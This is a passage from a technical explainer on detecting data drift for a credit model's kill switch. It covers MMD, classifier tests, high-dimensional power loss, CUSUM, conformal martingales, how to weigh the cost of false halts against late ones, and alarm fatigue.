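| High income, large loan | 40% | 10% |

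In both columns, half the applicants have low incomes and half of all applicants want small loans, so PSI, KS and Wasserstein are zero for each feature on these groupings. But the correlation between income and loan size has changed from 0.6 to −0.6, and most of the people asking for large loans are now the ones least able to repay them.

With only two features, the lender could treat the four combinations as bins, and PSI would be very high, at 1.66. This doesn't scale to many features, because twenty features with five bins each make about 95 trillion combinations, nearly all of them empty.

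Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids bins by comparing pairs of cases. It needs a kernel, a function k that scores the similarity of two cases from 0 to 1. With x and x′ drawn from the reference data and y and y′ from the window,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If the window and the reference come from the same distribution, a live case is on average as similar to a reference case as two reference cases are to each other, so the result is zero. For the table, we code low or small as −1 and high or large as +1, and define the similarity of two applicants as exp(−d²/4), where d is the distance between them. Identical applicants score 1, those who differ on one feature score 0.37, and those who differ on both score 0.14. The average similarity is 0.504 within either column and 0.432 between the columns, so MMD² is 0.144.

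To interpret that number, the lender needs to know what values chance alone would produce. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) sets out the usual method, a permutation test. The lender pools the live and reference cases, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and computes MMD again. Repeating this several hundred times shows how large MMD gets when the labels "live" and "reference" are meaningless, and the lender can compare today's value with those results.

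MMD takes a lot of computation, since comparing every pair among 100,000 reference cases requires about five billion similarity scores. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls both MMD and Wasserstein impractical for large volumes of data. An approximation called random Fourier features avoids most of the computation for MMD. It turns each case into a few hundred random wave-shaped features and compares their averages, so the work grows in proportion to the number of cases rather than to its square. The many-feature version of Wasserstein has a similar shortcut, which projects the data onto random directions and averages the one-dimensional distances.

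The last common method is to train a classifier to tell live cases from reference cases. The lender takes today's 1,000 applications and 1,000 from the reference data, trains on half of each and tests on the rest. If the two samples come from the same distribution, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy on the 1,000 held-out cases should be about 50%. Accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. For the data in the table above, the best possible classifier would be right 80% of the time.

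The classifier's accuracy also measures the size of the drift. Twice its margin over 50% estimates how much of the two distributions does not overlap, and the estimate is usually low because real classifiers are imperfect. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses accuracy as a measure of discrepancy and, by shuffling the labels, to compute a p-value. A classifier also ranks cases by how typical they are of the live data, which gives the person investigating a halt somewhere to start.

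The choice of classifier matters a lot. A plain logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so it would do no better than chance on the table above. A decision tree deep enough to combine the two features could find the pattern. Any classifier will also use a column that trivially identifies which sample a row came from, such as the application date.

### Why joint tests weaken as features multiply

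A joint test on everything isn't necessarily the lender's best choice, because the distance between two applicants adds up differences on every feature, including those that haven't changed.

If features are independent, normally distributed and scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two reference applicants averages 2 per feature. Shifting the mean of one feature by a full standard deviation raises the average squared distance between a live applicant and a reference applicant by 1, regardless of the number of features. With one feature, the average rises from 2 to 3. With 20 features, it rises from 40 to 41, while the squared distances for individual pairs have a standard deviation of about 13. With 1,000 features, it rises from 2,000 to 2,001, and the standard deviation is about 89.

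Reddi and colleagues found that when they held the total difference constant, MMD's power to detect it fell as features were added, whatever kernel width they chose. They were disputing a widespread belief that kernel tests cope well with many dimensions. They attributed the belief partly to experiments in which every added feature also shifted, so the total difference grew and the problem got easier. The usual kernel width, the median distance between pairs of cases, worked best for bell-shaped data but not for data with heavier tails.

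Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, studied the energy distance, a close relative of MMD that uses ordinary distances between cases. They found that as the number of features grows, it comes to detect only differences in the averages and in the total variance. Reversing a correlation changes neither, so a joint test that catches a reversal between two features may miss the same reversal among hundreds. If the lender is worried about particular combinations, such as income with loan size, testing those pairs directly is safer.

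The other solution is to reduce the number of dimensions before testing. This removes unaffected features that contribute only noise, and it also helps feature-by-feature tests. The standard Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5% by dividing 5% by the number of tests. In a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, one of those values would need a p-value below about 0.000016 to raise an alarm. With ten summary numbers, a p-value below 0.005 is enough.

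### "Failing Loudly" and its successors

Most later work starts from a study by Rabanser and colleagues. They used two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals, and altered the test sets in known ways. They added noise, rotated and shifted images, removed examples of one class, and made tiny adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied how strong the change was and whether it affected 10%, 50% or all of the images. They then tried to detect the change from samples of 10 to 10,000 images, in five runs that each used a different random split of the data.

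Before testing, they reduced the images in several ways. Some methods compressed each image into 32 numbers, and another used the ten class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier. They then applied either separate KS tests with the Bonferroni correction or a single MMD test. They also tested a classifier trained to separate live from reference images. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that some of these methods detected.

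| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on the image classifier's probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD on 32 numbers from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier, live against reference | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best-performing method used the deployed classifier's output probabilities. It also needed the least extra computation, since a team that runs a classifier already has them. Separate tests did about as well as joint ones, which surprised the researchers. The classifier trained to tell live inputs from reference inputs needed a lot of data, and with ten images it detected 1% of the shifts.

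These percentages are averages over a particular set of changes, so they can't be used to predict what a lender would see. The variation between changes is more useful. With 1,000 images, the best KS method caught 96% of the large shifts and 40% of the small ones. When only a tenth of the images had changed, the detection rate at that sample size was 54%. Reducing the data to fewer dimensions can also hide a change completely. Rabanser and colleagues thought this unlikely to happen by accident, but did not offer their method as a defence against someone doing it on purpose.

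A kill switch based on these tests could halt a model over a harmless difference. The tests reported drift between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which is a real difference but was harmless for the model.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated part of this work at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. Their detection rates were within three to five percentage points of the originals on average, which is reassuring, but they did not repeat the winning method. They also tested methods on public data streams with concept shift but no change in the distribution of the features. Joint tests detected the change in all five families of streams. PSI and other single-column tests for categorical data missed it in four, and detected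 it in the fifth only because of a quirk in how the stream was generated.

The lender can't yet use the joint tests to check for concept shift, because they include the true labels, which it won't have for a year.

In the larger experiment, Pullu and colleagues changed an artificial label by known amounts in a table of 137.5 million rows. The fast approximation of MMD checked about 2.75 million rows in under three seconds on a computing cluster. For the stronger changes, it detected 80% of the affected blocks and raised false alarms on 3% of the unaffected ones. It could not reliably detect changes that flipped fewer than 0.6% of the labels. The experiment provides less evidence about joint tests than the paper's title suggests, because the stronger changes also raised the share of positive labels in fully affected blocks from about 22% to about 32%. A check on that one column might have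 caught them.

Singh reached nearly the opposite conclusion about MMD, using a public set of census records with 14 features. The study simulated 30 days of monitoring and raised people's ages by 5 to 20 years, leaving the other features unchanged. The KS test detected drift on up to 90% of the drift days, a logistic regression classifier on up to 46%, and MMD on almost none. MMD measures a single distance across all the features together, which dilutes a change in only one of them. The study's description also doesn't mention rescaling the features, so those with large values may have masked the change in age. With no drift, PSI with a limit of 0.2 raised an alarm on all 30 days at 50 cases a day, on 12 days at 150, and on fewer than two at 200.

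The results can be reconciled because the data changed in different ways. Single-feature tests did best when Singh changed one feature and left the rest alone, and joint tests did best on the public streams, where only a relation between columns changed. The lender can't know which kind of change is coming, so it needs both a size measure for each important feature and one joint test on a small set of rescaled features.

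It should keep identifiers out of both. At Trendyol, the separate KS tests raised an alarm on every block, with or without drift, because some columns behaved like ID numbers and the reference came from a different part of the table. An application number would trigger an alarm every day for the lender, since each day's numbers are new.

### Scores for single inputs

Some teams score each input separately and then watch the scores. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case x lies from the reference average μ, allowing for how the features vary together. With Σ for the covariance matrix, which records those joint variations,

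D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose income and loan size have a correlation of 0.6 in the reference data. An applicant who is two standard deviations above average on both has a D² of 5. An applicant who is two above on income and two below on loan size has a D² of 20, although neither value is unusual on its own.

The formula treats the reference data as a single cloud around its centre. If the lender's customers are mostly students and pensioners, the centre lies between the two groups, where there may be hardly any customers, and an unusual applicant who falls there will look ordinary. Measuring the distance to the nearest reference cases avoids this problem because it assumes nothing about the shape of the data. But it requires a search through the reference data for every input, and with many features the nearest and farthest cases are at similar distances.

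Both scores work best when the change is large. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) ran a broad set of anomaly detectors on image embeddings and measured the chance that a shifted image gets a higher anomaly score than an original. Guessing would give 50%. Most detectors were close to that on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble an older one. Several scored above 80% on heavily distorted images and on drawings and other artistic versions.

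A score that is too weak to sort individual images may still detect a shift across a window of them. If shifted images outscore originals 55% of the time, chance would move that figure by only about one percentage point in a window of 1,000, so it would stand out clearly from the 50% expected without a shift.

A fall in the average of these scores can signal a problem, just as a rise can. If a fault empties every field and the pipeline fills in the training averages, each application sits exactly at the centre of the reference data, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, the most normal score possible.

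## Setting a threshold for a monitor that keeps checking

A significance level of 5% is the false alarm rate of a single test. A kill switch repeats its tests every day for years, and each repetition could halt the model because of a false alarm.

### Why a 5% test fails

Suppose the lender runs a KS test on each of its 20 features every day, uses the 5% critical value, and halts the model if any test fails. If the features are independent and nothing has drifted, all 20 tests pass on only 0.95^20, or 36%, of days, and the switch trips falsely on the other 64%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that even a single daily check at the 5% level will almost certainly raise a false alarm within a year. The chance of getting through 365 such checks without one is less than one in 100 million.

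A Bonferroni correction for the 20 features doesn't account for repeating the tests every day. It sets the level for each test at 0.25%, so the lender still gets a false halt about every three weeks. To expect only one false halt in 1,000 days, the lender has to correct for all 20,000 tests, which means a level of 0.005% for each.

With 100,000 reference applications and 1,000 live ones, tightening the significance level from 0.05 to 0.00005 raises the limit on the KS distance from 0.043 to 0.073. The limit less than doubles, even though the test is a thousand times stricter, because the probability of a chance gap falls very fast as the gap gets larger. Permutation tests such as the one for MMD are more of a problem, because a p-value of 0.00005 requires at least 20,000 shuffles, compared with the few hundred that people normally run.

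Correlated features change the 64% but not the 0.00005. If income and loan size move together, their false alarms tend to fall on the same days, so fewer days have any, but the expected number of false alarms stays the same.

### PSI when nothing has changed

A fixed PSI limit also has a false alarm rate, although nobody chose that rate. The chi-square approximation from the previous section gives the rate, and the table shows it for ten bins and 100,000 reference applications.

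| Applications in the window | Chance that PSI passes 0.2 without drift | PSI limit for one false alarm in 20,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 0.71 |
| 100 | 1.8% | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.0008% | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.036 |

If the lender switched from daily to hourly windows of about 42 applications and kept the limit at 0.2, a feature that had never raised a false alarm would raise one in about half of its checks. In daily windows, the same limit misses changes more than five times as large as chance could plausibly produce.

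The size of the reference data also matters, so *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022), which uses PSI to check that online experiments assign users evenly, includes both sample sizes in its formula. If the lender compares 100 applications with the previous 100, the noise doubles and the chance of exceeding 0.2 rises from 1.8% to 35%.

The chi-square formula underestimates false alarms in small windows. It predicts a rate of 19% where a simulation by Potgieter and colleagues with 50 cases gave 24%. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a method that avoids the formula. The lender draws an artificial window of the right size using the reference shares of each bin, computes PSI, and repeats this many times. The 5% limit is the value that only 5% of the results exceed. The method requires no live data and works for most other drift statistics. For a level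 of 0.00005, though, the lender would need around a million artificial windows, since 20,000 would contain only one result that extreme on average.

### Five detectors on days without drift

In the 30-day simulation, Singh also counted false alarms from four detectors besides PSI. The table gives the number of days with an alarm when nothing had drifted, averaged over five runs. The density difference method, which the earlier comparison left out, directly estimates the difference between the densities of the live and reference data.

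| Detector | 50 cases a day | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, limit 0.2 | 30 | 29 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Classifier, live against reference | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

PSI did even worse in small windows than the theory predicts. In windows of 100 cases, fourteen independent features with ten equal bins each should have produced about seven alarm days, but there were 29. Census columns with many rare values are a likely reason.

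The other rows are harder to trust. Fourteen separate KS tests at the 5% level should raise an alarm on about 15 days in 30, but Singh reports fewer than one. MMD is a single test, so at the same level it should have raised about 75 alarms in the 1,500 simulated days across all batch sizes, but it raised nine.

The study also tried a Bonferroni correction and reports that it substantially reduced false alarms, but the false-alarm figures in its tables are identical with and without the correction. The software may already have corrected the KS tests in the rows labelled "standard", which would explain both the low numbers and the lack of change. The paper also gives the corrected significance level, 0.05/14, as 0.007 instead of 0.0036. With 100 shuffles, the MMD p-values move in steps of about 0.01, which is too coarse to resolve either level.

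Singh used one dataset and drew the days without drift at random from a fixed table, so those days had no weekends, holidays or marketing campaigns. The advice to avoid PSI with fewer than about 200 cases is sound, mainly because the arithmetic supports it. The low counts for KS and MMD are not evidence that a lender could run them every day at 5%.

### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

A stricter daily test produces fewer false halts but is poor at detecting small, lasting changes. If the share of self-employed applicants rises from 20% to 20.6%, each day's figure looks ordinary because chance alone moves it by about 1.3 points. A month of slightly high figures would be much better evidence, but a daily test never combines them.

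The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, keeps a running total of the evidence of drift. As Bourazas (2026) explains in the university course *Statistical Process Control*, it converts each day's figure to a number of standard deviations above the normal average. It then subtracts an allowance k, so that the total tends to fall when there is no drift, and adds the result to the total. The procedure resets the total to zero whenever it drops below zero, and raises an alarm when it passes a limit.

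The best allowance is half the shift one wants to detect. In the course's example, the average rises by 0.45 standard deviations at check 11, the allowance is 0.25 and the limit is 5.597. The total is zero at check 7.

| Check | Value, in standard deviations | Value minus 0.25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.57 |
| 11 | 2.09 | 1.84 | 3.40 |
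| 12 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 4.14 |
| 13 | 2.90 | 2.65 | 6.79 |

(The totals come from unrounded values.) The alarm sounds at check 13, although no single value reached three standard deviations, the usual limit for a test on one check. It sounds this early because, by chance, three fairly high values had raised the total just before the change. If the total had been zero at check 10, the alarm would have sounded at check 15.

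The last zero also gives an estimate of when the change began. Here the estimate is check 8, three checks too early. After a halt, the lender could use such an estimate to choose which loan decisions to review.

A reversed version of CUSUM detects falls. The lender can also apply CUSUM to a drift statistic such as PSI, but the published limits are calculated for normally distributed values. PSI is skewed towards high values even without drift, so the lender would have to find its limit by simulation.

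### Run length and delay

The average run length of a repeated check is the mean number of checks between alarms when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of checks between the start of a change and the halt. Raising the threshold increases both.

Even with an average run length of 1,000 daily checks, the lender has a 31% chance of a false alarm in the first year and a 63% chance in the first 1,000 days, because the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution. Run length is measured in checks, so a monitor with the same run length that updates with every application would falsely halt the lender's model about once a day.

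The two numbers are related through the likelihood ratio, L, which is the probability of today's figure if the drift has happened divided by its probability if it hasn't. The general form of CUSUM keeps a running total of the logarithm of L, resets it to zero whenever it goes negative, as before, and trips when it reaches h. If the figure has a bell-shaped distribution, this is the procedure above on a different scale.

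The lower limit on the run length comes from an argument that *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends to many other settings. In this argument, someone stakes one new coin at every check, and each check multiplies everything staked so far by L. Without drift, L averages 1, so after n checks the total stake is worth n coins on average. Choosing when to stop doesn't change this, so the average value at the stop equals the average number of checks made by then. When CUSUM trips, the coin with the best starting time has grown to at least e^h, so the total stake is worth at least that much, and the average run length must be at least e^h.

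The delay depends on how fast the total climbs after the change. The average of ln L is then the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, which measures how easily one can tell the new distribution from the old one. Climbing to h takes about h/D checks. Combining the two results gives

delay ≈ ln(run length) / D

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula as a budget. Each observation after the change supplies D units of evidence, and the chosen run length sets how many units the detector must collect. Making false halts ten times rarer raises that number by ln 10, or about 2.3, so detection takes about 2.3/D more checks.

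For a normally distributed figure whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. If the shift is half a standard deviation, D is 0.125, and making false halts ten times rarer adds about 18 checks to the detection delay. If the shift is a full standard deviation, D is 0.5 and the same reduction adds about five checks, because doubling the shift cuts the added delay to a quarter.

The next table uses a more exact approximation by David Siegmund, which Bourazas gives, with the allowance tuned to each shift.

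| Average run length | Delay, shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Delay, shift of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 checks | 15 checks | 6 checks |
| 1,000 checks | 31 checks | 10 checks |
| 10,000 checks | 49 checks | 15 checks |

A daily one-sided test with a run length of 1,000 would take 208 checks on average to detect the smaller shift and 55 to detect the larger one.

The e^h bound is conservative. With h = ln 1,000, or 6.9, and a shift of half a standard deviation, the true run length for bell-shaped data is about 14,000 checks, well above the bound of 1,000, and the delay is about 52 checks. If the lender is confident that its data are bell-shaped, it can use a lower limit and reduce the delay to 31 checks. The higher limit adds three weeks to the delay, but its guarantee doesn't depend on the data's shape, provided that L still averages no more than 1 without drift.

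A cleverer procedure would not change the trade-off much. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts, Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that when the run length is large, no detector can have a detection delay shorter than ln(run length)/D, and that CUSUM reaches this bound. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a 2021 survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues, adds that a slightly modified CUSUM has the smallest possible worst-case delay at any run length.

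These results assume that the lender knows the size of the shift in advance. If the shift is much larger than expected, CUSUM can be slower than a plain daily test. A jump of four standard deviations usually trips the daily test at the first check, while a CUSUM tuned to one standard deviation usually needs two. Bourazas notes that people often run both together. Another solution is to average the likelihood ratio totals of several CUSUMs, each tuned to a different shift. Shin and colleagues prove that the run-length guarantee still holds after averaging. Using three CUSUMs instead of only the one tuned to the actual shift adds at most ln 3 to the evidence required, or about nine checks for the half-deviation shift.

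### Many features, both directions

False alarm rates add across monitors. Bourazas gives the rule for a pair in which one monitor detects rises and the other detects falls: the reciprocal of their joint run length is the sum of the reciprocals of their separate run lengths. Two such monitors with a run length of 400 each therefore have a joint run length of 200.

The lender's 20 features need 40 such monitors. Each monitor needs a run length of about 40,000 days to keep the overall rate to one false halt in 1,000 days. The detection delay then rises from 31 days to 60 for a shift of half a standard deviation, and from 10 to 18 for a full standard deviation, so monitoring every feature is a poor default. If only five features matter much to the model, monitoring only those five cuts the delay for the smaller shift to about 49 days.

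The sum is the right one when any alarm stops the whole model. If the lender can halt the model for one partner website and keep it running for the others, it may care more about the share of its halts that are false. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) separates three error measures for this situation: the chance of at least one false detection, the expected number of false detections, and the expected proportion of detections that are false. A long run length does not control the expected proportion. If nothing has changed and the lender acts on the first alarm, all its detections are false, however long it waited.

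According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), capping that proportion over unlimited time requires a threshold that rises as monitoring goes on, so late changes take a long time to detect. Both papers discuss a compromise called "error over patience", which measures errors relative to how long the monitoring has lasted.

### Betting that the data have changed

Conformal test martingales offer a different kind of guarantee, a cap on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses them to look for harmful drift and describes them as a series of bets.

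The monitor first gives each new application a strangeness score, such as its distance from the nearest reference cases. The application's conformal p-value is the share of cases, counting itself, that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If the new applications come from the same distribution as the old ones, every rank is equally likely, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the new applications are stranger, low p-values become more common.

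An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets all of it on each p-value being low. Each bet multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and one of 0.9 by 0.6. Without drift, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the game is fair. If drift makes applications so strange that no p-value exceeds 0.6, the money grows by about 19% per application in the long run and passes 100 after roughly 27 applications.

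Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance of ever reaching c times the starting money in a fair game to at most 1/c. If a bettor who started with 1 had more than a 1% chance of reaching 100, a plan to quit at 100 would be worth more than 1 on average, and the game wouldn't be fair. So if the lender halts the model when the money reaches 100, the chance of ever halting it falsely is at most 1%, even if the lender checks after every application for decades.

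But the bettor can easily lose nearly all the money before any drift starts. Staking everything on every application typically loses more than 4% each time when nothing has changed, even though the average payoff is 1, because a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. After 100 applications, the typical bettor has about 0.01 left, and a later drift has to multiply the money by 10,000 instead of 100. Practical strategies limit these losses by spreading the money over several bets, including one that stakes nothing. Prinster and colleagues' strategy keeps moving money between bets on low p-values, bets on high p-values and no bet.

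### Rarely wrong or probably never wrong

The same threshold gives very different protection against false halts under the two methods. A CUSUM that trips when the likelihood ratio total reaches 100 has an average run length of at least 100, so it may halt the model falsely several times a year. A conformal martingale with a threshold of 100 has at least a 99% chance of never halting the model falsely, and its average run length is infinite.

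Capping the chance of ever raising a false alarm delays detection, and the delay is longer when the change comes later. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, analyse a simple detector with this guarantee, whose delay grows roughly with the square root of the time before the change. They call it too conservative and propose a second detector that controls the run length instead.

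Farran's monitor starts a new bet at every check but gives later bets smaller stakes, so that the total stake never exceeds 1. With a 1% cap, a bet that starts at check 1,000 has to grow by a factor of about 100 million before it can trigger an alarm by itself. Even with ideal bets, a shift of half a standard deviation at that point would take about 147 checks to detect, compared with 37 for a bet that only has to grow by a factor of 100.

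In Farran's tests, the monitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of 10,000 simulated streams, within its cap of 5%, and detected an abrupt change after 77 observations on average. Of seven standard detectors run with their default settings, four raised false alarms in more than 90% of the streams during the 2,500 observations before the change. One of the four was Page-Hinkley, a variant of CUSUM, so a good procedure can be useless with an unsuitable threshold. ADWIN, which compares recent observations with earlier ones and adjusts its window length automatically, did better than Farran's monitor on both measures, raising false alarms in 0.9% of streams and detecting the change after 27 observations. But nothing guarantees that its false alarm rate would stay low in longer streams. All eight detectors used true outcomes, which the lender would have to wait a year for.

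If the lender expects to replace its model within 1,000 days, it only needs to cap the chance of a false halt over that period. A CUSUM with a run length of 100,000 has about a 1% chance of a false alarm in 1,000 checks, with delays of about 67 checks for the smaller shift and 20 for the larger. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves that the lower bound on the delay for any detector with such a cap grows with the logarithm of the period covered. Extending the protection from three years to 30 would therefore require another 2.3 units of evidence. Whether the lender should accept the added delay depends on how much a false halt and a late one would cost it.

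### When one check depends on the last

Most of these figures assume that checks are independent when there is no drift, which is seldom true in real applications. A busy payday week raises several days' values together, and CUSUM adds them up as if each were independent evidence. For a CUSUM with a nominal run length of 200, Bourazas gives a true run length of 38 when each value has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and 743 when the correlation is −0.5. The longer run length means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

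The usual remedy is to predict each day's figure from those of previous days and run CUSUM on the prediction errors, which should be close to independent. The lender could also include the day of the week in the prediction.

An error in the reference data affects every check in the same direction, so CUSUM accumulates it too. Suppose the lender used a reference of only 1,000 applications, of which 21.3% happened to be self-employed when the true share is 20%. Every day's figure would then look about one standard deviation low, and a CUSUM watching for falls would trip after about ten days. Even with 100,000 applications, an ordinary sampling error in the reference can shorten the run length for one direction from 1,000 checks to about 330. A CUSUM with a fixed reference, which suits a kill switch, therefore needs either a very large reference sample or a larger allowance.

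Conformal martingales require exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the applications is equally likely. This assumption fails if students apply mostly in the evening or if weekend applications differ from weekday ones. The bets are then no longer fair, so the money can grow without any lasting change in the applications, and Ville's 1% bound no longer applies. Shuffling each day's applications removes the patterns within a day but not those between days. Exactly fair bets also require adding each application to the comparison set after its turn. As Farran notes, the signal then fades because the set gradually fills with drifted cases, as a rolling reference does.

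A better solution is to define "no change" more loosely. Shin and colleagues' guarantee on the run length requires only that the bets be fair or unfavourable given everything that came before, so the data need not be independent. They tested their detector on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's points margins, which fit no standard distribution. They assumed only that no margin exceeds 80 points and that the average before the change was at most −1. With a guaranteed run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector found the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

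The lender could do the same with its self-employed applicants. If it accepts a share of up to 22% and wants to detect a rise to 30%, the monitor multiplies its total by 1.36 for each self-employed applicant and by 0.90 for each other applicant, and resets the total to 1 whenever it falls below 1. As long as the chance that the next applicant is self-employed stays at or below 22%, the average multiplier is at most 1, whatever the pattern of weekdays and paydays. For a run length of 1,000 days, or a million applications, the threshold is a million. If the share then rises to 30%, D is about 0.017 per application, and the switch trips after roughly 800 applications, in less than a day. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove that for very long run lengths no detector with the same guarantee can do better.

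## Weighing a false halt against a late one

The lender can tune its monitor to halt falsely once in 100 days or once in 100,000. The better setting depends on how much harm a false halt and a late one would each do, so the lender cannot choose it from statistics alone.

### What each mistake costs

If the lender halts a model that is working, 1,000 applications a day go to loan officers who can handle perhaps 300. Some applicants borrow elsewhere while they wait, and the officers, working late, approve some people the model would rightly have refused. If the lender halts a failing model too late, it will already have lent to people who can't repay and refused others who could.

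These costs are easy to measure inconsistently. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a cost table published with a German credit dataset. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to refusing someone who would have defaulted. But the bank's accounts look the same after either refusal, so both refusals must have the same cost. The 1 is a missed profit, which belongs in the table only as a gain from lending to someone who repays.

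To avoid this mistake, the lender can estimate its total result over the same period in all four cases. The invented figures below cover ten days, the time staff would take to find a fault without the switch.

| | Model keeps running | Lender halts the model | Effect of halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful drift | $600,000 | $550,000 | costs $50,000 |
| Harmful drift | $250,000 | $450,000 | saves $200,000 |

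Call the net cost of a needless halt C and the net harm avoided by a warranted one H. If p is the probability of harmful drift, a halt pays for itself on average when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C/(C + H)

For the lender, the break-even probability is 50,000/250,000, or 20%, so it should sometimes halt a model that is probably fine. Elkan makes the same point about card payments, where a bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate.

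Doctors use the same formula. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) credit it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example with the same ratio as the lender's, in which missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, so the threshold is 20%.

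Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting when doctors define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent. Harmful drift has a similar problem, because its definition includes a tolerance for extra losses. If the lender raises the tolerance, harmful drift becomes rarer but worse on average, so the lender has to use the same tolerance for p and H.

### Why most halts can be false

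A drift statistic doesn't give p. A p-value of 1% means that chance alone would produce a difference that large on one day in 100, but the share of alarms that are correct also depends on how rare harmful drift is.

Suppose harmful drift begins on one day in 500 and the monitor catches it 90% of the time. In 10,000 days there are 20 harmful drifts, and the monitor catches 18.

| Daily false alarm rate | Warranted halts | False halts | Share warranted | Savings minus costs |
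|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 100 | 15% | −$1.4 million |
| 0.1% | 18 | 10 | 64% | +$3.1 million |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, fewer than the break-even 20% of halts are warranted, so the lender would be better off without a switch. With a stricter limit on false alarms, the switch would in practice miss more drifts, but at 0.1% it is still worth having as long as it catches more than one drift in eight.

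Computer security has a more extreme version of this problem because attacks are a tiny share of the activity a monitor examines. Axelsson (1999) concluded that the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's usefulness more than the detection rate does, and that the false alarm rate may have to be as low as one in 100,000. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal costs too much and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, so it proposes policies based on waiting times.

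Even where failures are common, a monitor can reject far more good cases than bad ones. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find the runway in landing pictures and gave it three monitors. One checked the aircraft's position and angle, one checked simple picture properties such as brightness, and one looked for unusual values inside the model. The monitors rejected single pictures instead of halting the model after a window of inputs, but they could make the same two mistakes as a kill switch.

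The model was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test pictures. Together, the monitors caught about half of those errors, but they also rejected 31.1% of all pictures even though the model had got them right. Only 24% of the rejections were warranted, slightly better than the 20% expected from rejecting pictures at random. For the brightness monitor, the closest of the three to an input drift check, the figure was 21%. That monitor rejected far more of the artificially damaged pictures, and under the heaviest noise it rejected every one, including the 18% that the model still got right. Dario and colleagues call this loss of availability a major open challenge.

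They measured it with definitions from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), which separates the hazard a monitor removes, the hazard that remains, and the loss of service it causes. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes how researchers estimate these three quantities for a whole system by running the same scenarios with and without the monitor. The lender could replay a past year of applications with and without the monitor and calculate the difference in money.

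### When staff stop trusting the switch

Frequent false halts also lead staff to ignore or override the switch. Hospitals have long had this problem with software that supports clinicians' decisions. According to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, clinicians override between 49% and 96% of its alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two large medical centres in which the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Many overrides are justified, so a high rate may mean that the alerts are poor.

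People who get used to ignoring false alarms can start ignoring alarms that matter too. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that 30 of 48 studies reported mostly negative effects of alerts, and in some of them staff had deliberately disabled alarms. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* also lists delayed responses and growing scepticism.

A halt is harder to ignore than an alert because the model stops whether or not anyone reads a message. But staff can still restart the model without looking for the cause, or raise the limit that triggers a halt. If only 15% of halts are warranted, an employee who always restarts the model at once will be right 85% of the time, and that habit will be hard to break when there is a real fault.

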